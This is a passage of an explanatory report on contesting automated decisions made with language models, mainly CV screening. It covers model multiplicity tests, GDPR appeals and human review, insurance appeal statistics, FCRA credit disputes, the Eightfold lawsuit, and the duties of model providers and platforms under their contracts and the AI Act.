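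The 0.36 is an estimated minimum for the chance that a model drawn from this process would get this applicant wrong, not the probability that this particular rejection was wrong. With only 50 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.49, and the method tends to underestimate the true minimum.

This measure can never exceed 0.5, and it doesn't show which decision most of the models reach. If 45 of the 50 models would accept the applicant, it falls to 0.10, even though those 45 contradict the employer's decision. The applicant should therefore ask how many models would accept them and how many would reject them. Freiesleben and colleagues set no level at which the employer must reverse its decision. If the split is 18 to 32, it would be sensible for a recruiter to read the application, because the choice of model could have decided the outcome.

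A platform that trains its own model has the data and software to run this test, but the employer usually does not. The applicant would need to know how many models the platform trained, what it varied, and how many would accept the application. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every equally good model is generally infeasible, so researchers often take a sample or search for particular models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a sample contains only models that the chosen training methods can produce, so a platform that varied only the random numbers might find less disagreement than one that also varied other arbitrary settings.

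### When the platform cannot retrain the model

In the payroll example, the platform rents a closed language model, so only the model provider could train 50 alternatives, and it is unlikely to do so for one job applicant. The retired version would have scored the applicant 72, but it is not a random draw from the same process, and the provider says the new version is better overall. The platform could try several cheaper tests instead.

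| What changes | What stays the same | What the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance, through repeated runs | The model, instructions and CV | Whether luck affected the outcome |
| The wording of the instructions | The model and CV | Whether the platform's choice of words affected it |
| The wording of the CV | The model, instructions and facts | Whether writing style affected it |
| The model, by using other companies' models | The instructions and CV | Whether the choice of supplier affected it |

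Suppose 18 of 50 repeated runs score the applicant at 70 or more. The same calculation applies if the original score was a random draw from the same process as these runs. At least 36% of the runs are wrong about the applicant. The employer cannot reply that its own system is better than the alternatives, because every run comes from that system. But all the runs also share whatever the model learned in training. If all 50 score about 64 because the model gives lower scores for career gaps, the estimated minimum error rate is zero, yet the rejection may still be wrong. Averaging the runs would reduce random variation but not remove this shared error.

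Changing the wording of the instructions comes closer to the definition used by Freiesleben and colleagues, because the platform chose that wording, perhaps for no strong reason. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) calls the resulting disagreement "prompt multiplicity". On a set of medical questions, models' overall accuracy barely changed between prompts, but their answers to more than half of the questions did. If 18 of 50 wordings led to acceptance, two wordings picked at random would agree only about 54% of the time (0.36² + 0.64²), below the 80% that the paper mainly uses as the minimum for calling an answer consistent. Rewording does not expose errors that the model always makes. One model kept choosing an antibiotic with known risks for a pregnant patient, whatever the order of the options.

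The platform would also need to show that the different wordings are equally good, which is difficult because CVs have no correct score. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution, using pairs of CVs in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of pairs, but several other models did so less often. A platform could write many versions of its instructions, keep those that do equally well on such pairs, and then count how many would accept the payroll applicant. It should choose the versions before seeing the applicant's CV, so that it can't pick those that support the rejection. Even then, the test covers only the platform's choices and not the model provider's.

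Rewriting the CV is a different kind of test because it changes the input. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested AI systems on consumer complaints rewritten in 36 styles. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money 2.6–6.3% of the time. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), small open models compared pairs of candidates, and 28–46% of the comparisons changed when only the presentation did. The second range is higher partly because some candidates were equally qualified, and even a shift from a tie to a narrow lead counted as a change.

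If two versions of the payroll CV with the same facts score 68 and 72, the applicant faces the same problem as with a counterfactual explanation. One of the two decisions is probably wrong, but it could be the acceptance. A decision that changes with rewording may also be correct. Alsayed added a check that withheld decisions if rewording might change them, and it blocked 11 more decisions, ten of which had agreed with the reference judgment.

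Other companies' models often disagree too. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three language models reached different final judgments on 39% of CVs. Some models also give higher scores than others, so a cut-off of 70 can be stricter with one model than with another. Their developers used different training data and made different choices, so these models do not form a Rashomon set as Freiesleben and colleagues define it. The employer can reasonably say that it chose a better model.

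Agreement between models also does not prove that the employer was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that when two models were both wrong on one multiple-choice test, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. Their errors in rating CVs were also correlated. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compares ten open models before and after additional training to follow instructions. The share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% before the training to 17.3% after it. If ten other models also reject the payroll applicant, they may all be making the same mistake.

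## Appealing to the deployer

The payroll applicant appeals to the employer, the only company in the chain that can put them back on the shortlist. Somebody else may start the job before the applicant receives any data or test results, so the applicant should appeal at once with whatever evidence they have and add the rest as it arrives.

### What to send, and when

Automated rejections often come from an address that accepts no replies. The appeal should go to the recruiter or manager named in the job advert, with a copy to the employer's data protection officer. It can be short:

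> I applied for the payroll administrator job on 3 November and received a rejection that evening. I believe software made this decision. No exception in Article 22(2) of the GDPR appears to allow that. If one does, Article 22(3) gives me the right to a human review. During the fourteen-month gap in my CV, I ran the monthly payroll for a small charity. I attach a letter from its treasurer. Please have someone with the authority to change the decision read my whole application and this letter, without applying any automatic cut-off, and decide whether to invite me to interview. Please keep the vacancy open until then. By 17 November, please tell me the reviewer's role, what the reviewer read and the reasons for the decision.

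An applicant in the UK would cite Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR instead. If a recruiter read the application, the legal right may not apply, but the employer can still reconsider the decision.

The charity work gives the employer new information to consider. Of the grounds that Freiesleben and colleagues accept for reversing a decision, a relevant fact that the system never saw is the easiest to raise on the first day, because the applicant already has the proof. The applicant usually can't raise errors in the data, such as a missing certificate, until the employer sends a copy of what the system read.

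The letter is a request for a person to read the application rather than for a new score. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which looks to administrative law for lessons, raises the question of whether an algorithmic review would produce the same decision. Even if the score changed slightly by chance, it could easily stay below 70.

If the employer has already filled the job, the applicant can ask for a written decision on whether the rejection was wrong, and for an interview when a similar post comes up. A written admission of error would also support a later complaint or claim.

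| When | What the applicant does | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the rejection | Sends the appeal, and the request for data as a separate email | The CV file as uploaded, the advert, the rejection and both emails |
| Two working days later | Asks whether a person has the appeal and whether the job is still open | The reply, or a note that none came |
| When the data arrive | Points out any error and attaches proof | The data exactly as the employer sent them |
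| Two weeks after the appeal | Sends a reminder to a more senior manager | The decision and the reasons for it |
| One month after the appeal | Treats silence or an empty reply as a refusal | A one-page timeline for a regulator or lawyer |

Only the one-month limit, which comes from the GDPR, has legal force. The earlier dates are requests that an employer can ignore. An appeal does not usually pause the time limit for a discrimination claim, so the applicant should look up that limit on the first day. After any phone call, it helps to send a same-day email recording who said what.

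In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI systems. They advise people to document the harm early and, at the same stage, find out which companies supplied the system. The applicant's timeline should therefore name the platform, and the model provider if the employer discloses it.

A person refused a loan can send the bank much the same letter, attach payslips or a corrected credit record, and ask it to reopen the application. Appeals against decisions by public agencies usually have a formal deadline, and missing it can end the case.

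### What makes a review real

A reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, but that authority is useless if the employer doesn't also give the reviewer the access needed to use it. If the platform lets only an administrator reopen a rejected application, a recruiter without administrator rights can agree with the applicant but can't reopen the application.

The reviewer needs the CV as the applicant uploaded it, the new evidence, the job criteria, the score and the cut-off. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily, and a reviewer who starts from a score of 64 may look for reasons to justify it. Reading the application before seeing the score reduces that risk. The score is still useful afterwards, because a large gap between it and the reviewer's own opinion suggests that something went wrong earlier in the process.

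A reviewer may be able to read a CV in two minutes, but not also check a treasurer's letter against it and write down reasons. Organisations that expect to run appeals know that human review has limits. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics in 2019. Several submitters called for human review, but the submissions also included concerns about tired or complacent reviewers, bias and large caseloads. National Australia Bank objected that a decision remade by a human can be hard to reproduce. Written criteria would reduce that problem, and the employer already needs them to instruct the platform.

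Independence is the hardest condition for a small employer to meet. The manager who set the cut-off at 70 has a reason to defend it, so someone else should review the appeal. But a small company may have only one person who handles hiring. The software company Adobe told the Australian government that a duty to provide internal review could burden small businesses. Sending appeals to the platform would not solve this, because the platform would be judging its own product.

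### Signs of an empty review

An employer that meets none of these conditions can still reply that a member of staff has looked at the application again. The reply often gives some indication of what happened.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The reply comes within minutes | The case was simple and a reviewer was free | When did the reviewer open the application? |
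| The wording matches the first rejection | The employer uses standard letters | What did the reviewer make of the charity work? |
| The reviewer saw only the score | None, unless a colleague read the CV | Which documents did the reviewer read? |
| The reply gives a new score but no reasons | The employer corrected the data and ran the system again | Could the reviewer have ignored the score? |
| The reviewer "cannot change the system's decision" | A colleague has the necessary access | Who can reopen the application? |

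Standard wording is weak evidence by itself, because an employer with dozens of appeals will use a template. The evidence is much stronger if two applicants who sent different material find the same reasons in their letters.

The platform's records may show whether a person reviewed the application. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, though not normally which employee did so. If the employer claims it carefully reviewed an application on 12 November, but the platform's log shows that nobody opened it after the 3rd, the applicant has good grounds for a complaint. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not support its claim of human review.

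A deployer may also avoid the review altogether. Pi and colleagues sorted the responses in their 43 cases into six kinds: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting the challenge, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and making concessions or delaying. An employer that says the platform handles all scoring is denying responsibility. One that points to the platform's bias audit is justifying the algorithm, and one that invites the applicant to try again in six months is probably delaying. The cases were prominent and well documented, so they do not show how often ordinary employers respond in these ways.

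Pi and colleagues recommend framing a challenge around procedural rights as well as technical faults. This suits the payroll applicant, who cannot prove a fault in a language model but can easily ask who read the treasurer's letter.

### What people want from an appeal

Article 22(3) lets people contest a decision but does not set out how. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) classify rights to contest into four types using two distinctions. The first is between rules, which fix the steps in advance, and standards, which leave the details open. The second is between rights that mainly guarantee a procedure and those that also give people substantive rights, such as a ground on which they are entitled to win.

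On these axes, Article 22(3) looks like a standard that mainly guarantees a procedure. The employer must let the applicant contest the rejection, but the article lists no fact that would oblige the employer to reverse it. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is more specific. It defines the billing errors that a credit card customer can dispute and sets deadlines for the card company's answer.

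The Australian submissions left a similar gap. They broadly described a person learning of the decision, receiving an explanation, asking for a review and getting a new decision, but according to *Conceptualising Contestability*, none explained in detail how the person would ask for the review. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect than of what rejected people need.

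For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each read a fictional letter in which their city, with help from an AI system, accused them of letting a home illegally. The letter mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use.

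All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out. A list of weighted features, such as "street code +3.87", did not explain this. One participant wanted the city to "tell me the things I have actually missed". Participants generally preferred a human reviewer because they thought a person could deal with unclear cases and doubted that an AI reviewer could change the result. Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they could not see how to use the information. A few thought the city should compensate people for time spent disproving a false accusation.

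All the participants had university degrees and none had received a real accusation, so other people might behave differently. Some admitted that, outside the interview, they would not have read the information about the system. An employer should therefore put the reason for the rejection in the first paragraph of its reply and the technical details at the end.

Offering an appeal does not necessarily make people feel fairly treated. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them improved participants' sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness. Participants used their appeals to dispute the decision and to object to automation, inconsistent treatment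 and the aims of moderation. A reviewer who can change only one decision cannot address most of these objections.

Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023), however, found no evidence that human oversight made a loan decision procedure seem fairer, although the chance to contest the result did. Their experiment, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, showed 267 people versions of a decision with and without explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the result. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) takes this to suggest that human oversight alone may not be enough.

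Yurrita et al. (2025) tested how 223 people responded to three features of an automated enforcement decision: the profile of the human decision-maker, the type of model and the source of the data. Only the profile affected how able and well-meaning the decision-maker seemed. An employer could therefore gain some trust by stating the reviewer's role and experience, although that reviewer could still fail to examine the decision properly.

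All three experiments measured opinions rather than whether appeals corrected wrong decisions, which matters more to someone who wants an interview. None involved job applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) turns to recruitment and hypothesizes that job seekers value an appeal more when a human already takes part in the decision. It also considers the opposite possibility, that an appeal matters most when AI decides alone.

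Some researchers think an appeal comes too late. Alfrink and colleagues want designers to make AI systems open to challenge throughout their life cycle, an approach known as contestability by design. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Alfrink's team reviewed the literature and identified five features of such systems, including built-in safeguards, and six development practices. The team then used these to design a concept for a public-sector system, and found that limited staff and money would make it hard to run. One of the 21 interviewees had a simpler version of the idea, in which employees would challenge the AI's result before sending anyone a letter. The logistics company could do this by having a recruiter read every application that scores between 60 and 70 before the platform rejects it.

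### How often people appeal and win

The best figures on appeals come from US health insurance, where many insurers must report them. KFF, a health policy research organisation, published three analyses in 2026. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers requests for approval before treatment. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* covers claims for payment after treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* has the newest success rates for appeals, based on requests in 2025.

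Medicare is the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run version. Medicaid covers people on low incomes, and the ACA Marketplace is for people who buy their own insurance.

| Type of decision | Year | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly | 93 |
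| Traditional Medicare, before treatment | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 18 |
| ACA Marketplace, after treatment | 2024 | About 0.3% | About 34% | 1 |
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment | 2025 | Not given | 67% | Unknown |
| Medicaid managed care, before treatment | 2025 | Not given | 47% | Unknown |
| ACA Marketplace, before treatment | 2025 | Not given | 43% | Unknown |

The two Medicare Advantage rates do not show that appeals became less successful, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by the number of members.

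A high success rate on appeal also does not mean that most refusals were wrong. Of every 1,000 refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2024, insurers reversed 93 on appeal and upheld 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. If all 885 were correct, about 9% of refusals were wrong. If the 885 were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 81% were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true figure may well lie between the two. This matters in the litigation over the nH Predict algorithm. Some reversals may not involve an error of judgement, because the first request may have lacked a document.

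The rules on appeals seem to affect how often appeals succeed. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to examine the first appeal carefully. Medicaid managed care and the ACA Marketplace have no such automatic medical review, and their success rates are lower. But independent review cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2024 the success rate among Medicare Advantage insurers ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene.

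Many people also do not know their rights. In a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 34% of Marketplace customers knew they could take a refusal to an outside body. Customers did so for about 4% of the refusals that insurers had upheld.

Appeals are probably rarer and less successful in hiring than in insurance. A doctor can appeal for a patient and supply medical records, whereas a job applicant usually writes alone. An insurer can approve one more treatment without refusing somebody else's, but the logistics company has only one payroll job. Lending is closer to insurance because a bank can grant another loan, but a borrower has no equivalent of a doctor who has already judged the loan necessary. KFF's figures also include refusals in which AI played no part.

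They are still useful for estimating the employer's workload. If the 1,700 automatically rejected applicants appealed as rarely as Marketplace customers, the employer would get about five appeals. At the Medicare Advantage rate it would get 196, which would take 49 hours at fifteen minutes each. Reading all 1,700 applications for two minutes each would have taken 57 hours. If applicants know about the appeal and use it, handling their appeals could therefore take up most of the time the employer saved through automation. Yurrita and colleagues see the same conflict in public agencies, and conclude that an agency unable to give people a proper hearing might have to stop using the system.

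### What the employer still cannot change

Even if the appeal succeeds and a recruiter invites the applicant to an interview, the score is still 64. If the applicant later applies for another payroll job at the same company, the platform will send the same CV to the same model, and the score will probably fall below 70 again. Other employers that use the platform with similar instructions may also reject the applicant, and they won't know about the successful appeal.

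*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that a credible second look needs remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. The employer can fix the outcome, but it controls only part of the rule. It can lower the cut-off or switch off automatic rejection, but it cannot see how the model treats career gaps, rewrite the platform's instructions or bring back the old version of the model.

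The employer could still help other applicants if it knew what had gone wrong. Without the new version's eight-point penalty, people with long career gaps who scored between 62 and 69 would probably have passed. If 40 of the 1,700 fit that description, a recruiter could read their applications in 80 minutes. But the employer can't learn from one successful appeal that the model changed. The recruiter may reasonably attribute the reversal to the charity work and not investigate further.

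An interviewee in the study by Yurrita and colleagues said that when a city buys its system from a company, the company should have to correct the system, but the city should answer to the citizen, who may not know that the company exists. Participants also thought it more realistic to challenge the system as a group, because several similar cases could reveal a pattern that one person would miss. Pi and colleagues found that the gains from successful challenges were often partial or reversible, and they advise people to keep up the pressure until the promised change has happened.

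The applicant's last letter to the employer should therefore ask it to report the overruled score and the reviewer's reasons to the platform, and to pass on the platform's answer. Otherwise the employer may treat the case as a one-off and close it, and the platform may never learn that a recruiter disagreed with its score.

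## Getting an error corrected at the platform or model provider

A recruiter who overrules the score changes the company's decision but not the score itself. Correcting the record behind the score, or the way the system calculates it, requires reaching a company further upstream. Most deployment chains have no set procedure for that. US credit reporting has had one since the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970.

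### How a credit report dispute works

A credit report usually involves three firms: the lender or employer that uses it, the agency that compiles it (such as Equifax, Experian or TransUnion), and the "furnisher" that supplied the information, often another bank. They correspond roughly to the deployer, the platform and a data supplier.

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because their credit report lists a $900 debt that belongs to somebody else. The Act sets out what happens next:

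1. The bank must send an adverse-action notice, which gives the agency's name and contact details and explains that the agency did not make the decision.
2. The person has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of their file, which must include the sources of the information.
3. The person disputes the debt with the agency, free of charge, and can attach evidence.
4. Within five business days, the agency must send the dispute and all the relevant information to the furnisher, which must investigate and report back.
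5. The agency normally has 30 days to finish its reinvestigation, or up to 45 if the person sends more evidence during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it cannot verify.
6. If the person asks, the agency must tell recent recipients of the report about the deletion. For employers, this covers the previous two years.

The rule on unverifiable information matters most because the person does not have to prove that the debt belongs to someone else. If the furnisher has lost its records and cannot confirm the debt, the agency must delete it.

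Job applicants can object earlier. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a report must first send them a copy and a summary of their rights. According to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*, the employer then waits before sending the final notice. The Act does not specify how long, but many employers allow five business days. The payroll applicant would have had time to point out a missing certificate while the job was still open.

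Few AI laws copy even the first step, in which the deployer names the upstream company. Connecticut will come close from October 2027, when employers there will have to give applicants the trade name of the decision technology they use, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

People who find an error should send the dispute to the credit reporting agency even if they also write to the bank, because they can sue a company that supplied the data (a furnisher) for a poor investigation only if the agency referred the dispute to it. In *Panchenko v. Comenity Capital Bank*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Oleksandr Panchenko claims that an identity thief opened credit card accounts in his name. Comenity reported the resulting debt to all three large agencies. Panchenko discovered the debt after moving to the United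 States from Ukraine in April 2023, disputed it without success, and sued the bank.

### How often disputes correct the error

The most careful study is an old one, a 2012 Federal Trade Commission report to Congress for which 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found a possible error that could affect their credit score, and 21% had a report changed after a dispute. Roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute got some change. About 13% of all participants saw their score change, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have brought them cheaper credit.

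In a follow-up published in 2015, nearly 70% of the people with unresolved disputes still thought at least some of the information was wrong. Nobody independently checked whether it was, so either they or the agencies may have been mistaken.

Later figures are less reliable. In 2024, *Consumer Reports* asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and 44% of more than 4,000 found at least one error, but people who already suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that handles complaints about financial companies, received about 3.2 million complaints in 2024, more than 80% of them about credit or consumer reporting. These complaints include repeats and some that credit repair firms wrote, so they can't be used to count errors.

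The procedure has a known weakness at the referral. The CFPB found in 2012 that the agencies passed about 85% of disputed items to furnishers, usually as a short code without the person's documents. The agencies have since built a way to forward documents, but a furnisher that only compares the dispute with the record containing the mistake will confirm the mistake. In 2021, the three agencies reported giving relief in fewer than 2% of the complaints the CFPB sent them that the law required them to review, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The CFPB later noted some improvement.

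A dispute also can't fix a fault in the agency's own software. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement over alleged credit* (2026) describes a claim that a coding error at one agency altered some people's credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. Anyone who checked their file might have found every entry correct. A court gave preliminary approval to the settlement in August 2026, more than four years later. The payroll applicant faces a similar fault, since the new version of the model lowered the score even though the CV hadn't changed.

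Even the CFPB has had claims dismissed for being filed too late, in a lawsuit against a credit reporting agency. Orrick's *District court allows CFPB’s amended FCRA claims to proceed against credit reporting* (2025) reports that the court allowed an amended version in October 2025, after the CFPB alleged that the two sides had accidentally left the credit reporting agency out of an agreement to suspend the time limit.

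### Whether an AI profile is a "consumer report"

Two job applicants in California, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under the same Act in January 2026. Eightfold supplies hiring software to Microsoft, PayPal and other large employers. Kistler and Bhaumik argue that it compiles reports on applicants and sells them to employers, which would make it a consumer reporting agency with the duties described above. This argument does not require them to prove that the software discriminates.

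The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026) describes how Eightfold allegedly produces its "Match Score", which runs from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. A language model first compares the meaning of the CV with that of the job description. The system then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the applicant's likely future job titles, and the applicant's resemblance to people who have done the job well. Finally, a model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs combines these features into a prediction.

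The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, tracks applicants' devices, and infers characteristics not stated in their applications. Kistler, who has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal around 17 December 2025. The application form's web address included Eightfold's name. PayPal did not interview Kistler, who says nobody provided a copy of a report or a chance to correct one. The complaint does not give Kistler's score or show that it caused the rejections.

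Eightfold denies the allegations. In a July brief summarised in MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026), it argued that it is a software company, does not compile dossiers from third-party sources and does not sell reports. It has also said it uses data that candidates intentionally share or its customers provide.

According to Epstein Becker Green, the questions for the court are whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, whether its scores are consumer reports, and whether an exemption applies. The exemption covers information solely about dealings between the person and the company making the report. A similar question came up in *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, a 2015 case about a feature that helped employers find an applicant's former colleagues without telling the applicant (Mintz, 2015). The court dismissed that case, partly because LinkedIn's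 users had supplied their own work histories. The plaintiffs in *Kistler* have a stronger case if they can show that Eightfold gathers data from other sources.

In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that supports them. Under that guidance, a company could be a consumer reporting agency if it used data from other employers or public sources to score workers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the Act has not changed. The case moved from a California state court to a federal one, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on 4 August 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green published its review, around September, so the case has not yet settled any of the three questions.

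Even in the United States, a win for the plaintiffs might not help someone in the payroll applicant's position. The payroll platform scores only the CV, the job description and its own instructions. If it uses no data from other employers or public sources, it looks more like rented software than a company that compiles files. The Act is even less likely to cover the model provider, which does not assemble files on named applicants to sell to employers.

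Applicants would also find factual errors easier to dispute than scores. Kistler could dispute a wrong job title much as a borrower disputes a debt. A score of 2.5 out of 5 is a prediction, so it is harder to call inaccurate if the facts behind it are correct. The Act also lets agencies leave "risk scores or predictors" out of the file they send people on request. But the employer must provide a copy of the report before rejecting someone, so the applicant should see the Match Score if it is part of the report.

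### What the companies' contracts allow

Outside credit reporting, contracts largely determine who must correct what. Three large model providers have usage policies that restrict automated decisions about employment.

| Model provider | Date of policy | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions, including on employment, without human review |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | A qualified professional must review the decision, and people must be told about the AI, but only for consumer-facing uses |
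| Google | December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in areas such as employment without human supervision |

Providers revise these policies often, so the applicant should look up the version that applied on the day of the rejection.

The automatic rejection of 1,700 people appears to breach the OpenAI and Google conditions. Under Anthropic's conditions, the platform could argue that it sells to businesses and its scores are not consumer-facing, although the rejections reach individuals. In any case, a model provider sees requests to score CVs but not whether a recruiter later reads the CVs. It could suspend the platform's account, but that would disrupt every employer that uses the platform and would not reverse this applicant's rejection.

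The applicant cannot normally enforce the policy, because it is part of a contract between the platform and the model provider. Citing it in a letter to the platform can still help. A platform that learns a customer's settings seem to break the policy has a reason to change those settings, because it could lose access to the model.

The financial terms give the model provider little reason to investigate. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard business terms from 2025 generally limit liability to what the customer paid over twelve months. If a platform pays one cent per CV and scores a million CVs a year, the limit is $10,000, however many applicants the model marked down. Both companies promise to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims, and customers must defend them against certain claims about the customers' own products. These clauses divide costs between the firms but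 do not decide whether the applicant can sue any of them.

Contracts between platforms and employers can have the same gaps. Epstein Becker Green warn employers about agreements that limit the supplier's liability to subscription fees and disclaim any promise of legal compliance. Bloomberg Government advise employers to cover accuracy in the contract and to test how quickly the supplier can correct an error. An employer could run that test before signing by sending the platform a CV that its software has misread and timing the correction.

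Cobbe and colleagues criticise suppliers' take-it-or-leave-it terms for favouring the bigger firm. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reply that this criticism may overlook how hard it would be to negotiate a separate contract for every link in a chain that keeps changing. The objection is fair for a small platform with several suppliers. Even without negotiation, a standard clause could require each supplier to name a contact for errors and answer within a set time.

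An affected person can write to a model provider, but the large providers' contact addresses are meant for privacy requests and reports of harmful output. Under OpenAI's European privacy policy, people can request a correction if ChatGPT produces false information about them, though OpenAI warns that a correction may be technically impossible. That procedure concerns OpenAI's own chatbot. If a recruitment platform used a provider's paid interface to score an applicant, the provider will probably refer the applicant back to the platform.

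### What the GDPR requires firms to pass on

In the EU and the UK, Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. This right covers the text the platform extracted from the CV. According to the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, it can also cover a score or category based on wrong information.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, who had failed an accountancy exam in Ireland and wanted to see his marked script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were personal data. He could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers, but the data would be inaccurate if, for example, the examiners had lost some pages or mixed up two candidates' scripts. A CV that reaches the model without the payroll certificate is like a script with a missing page. A score of 64 for a complete CV is more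 like a harsh mark, and the employer can argue that it accurately records what the model produced.

Article 19 requires a controller that corrects data to inform every recipient it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the applicant asks, the controller must also name those recipients. Article 19 doesn't require the controller to inform the source it got the data from.

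Suppose the employer had bought a background file that wrongly recorded a dismissal for theft. If the applicant complains only to the employer, the employer must correct its own copy and tell the platform, but the data supplier can keep the false entry and sell it to the next employer. If the applicant complains to the supplier, which is normally a controller for its own database, the supplier must correct the original and inform everyone it sent the entry to. In US credit reporting, the agency has to refer the dispute to the source, but under the GDPR the applicant has to find the source and write to it, so the first data request should ask where the information came from.

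Under Article 28, the employer's contract with the platform must require the platform to help with people's requests, and the platform must place the same data protection duties on the model provider. If the model provider fails to meet them, the platform remains fully liable to the employer. The applicant therefore has to persuade only the employer, which can instruct the platform to restore the missing certificate and score the CV again. But these duties concern the handling of personal data, and they do not clearly oblige a model provider to change a model that read the CV correctly but gave too little weight to the experience in it.

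Article 26 requires joint controllers to agree who answers requests and to make the essence of that agreement available to applicants. An employer may be a joint controller even if it cannot see the data. In 2018, the Court of Justice held that a German education company shared responsibility for the visitor data that Facebook collected through the company's page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. In a later case, the Court limited this responsibility to the operations that a firm helps to determine. So an employer that chose the scoring criteria with the platform could be responsible for the scoring, but not for the platform's later use of the CVs to train its own model.

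### What the AI Act adds, and whom it leaves out

Article 25 of the AI Act requires the written agreement between the platform and its suppliers. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. A well-drafted agreement could require the model provider to announce changes in advance, keep the old version available for testing and answer questions about a suspected fault. The article does not list any of these duties, and the applicant is not a party to the agreement.

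The article works differently if the logistics company sets up a general chatbot to screen CVs instead of using a recruitment platform. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the company would become the "provider" under the Act. The chatbot's maker would then have to cooperate with the company, unless the maker had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. If the maker's terms included this restriction, the company could have a platform's duties but little of the information it needs to meet them.

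Two other duties could help a complaint reach the platform and lead to a correction. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor high-risk systems and, where relevant, report back to the provider. Under Article 20, a platform that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw or disable it. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes questions about how platforms use the information they gather after a system goes on sale in their risk management, and whether they have a corrective process for each new risk. A report from the logistics company that a recruiter overruled a score of 64 is the kind of information such a process needs. But Articles 20, 25 and 26 will not apply to recruitment systems until December 2027, and none of them requires anyone to tell the applicant what the platform found.

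The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, includes a complaint procedure for copyright holders. Model providers that sign the copyright chapter promise to name a contact and let rightsholders submit complaints electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is clearly unfounded or they have already answered an identical one. Under the transparency chapter, platforms can ask for additional information about a model and should normally receive an answer within 14 days. The code provides no equivalent procedure for someone rejected because of a model's output.

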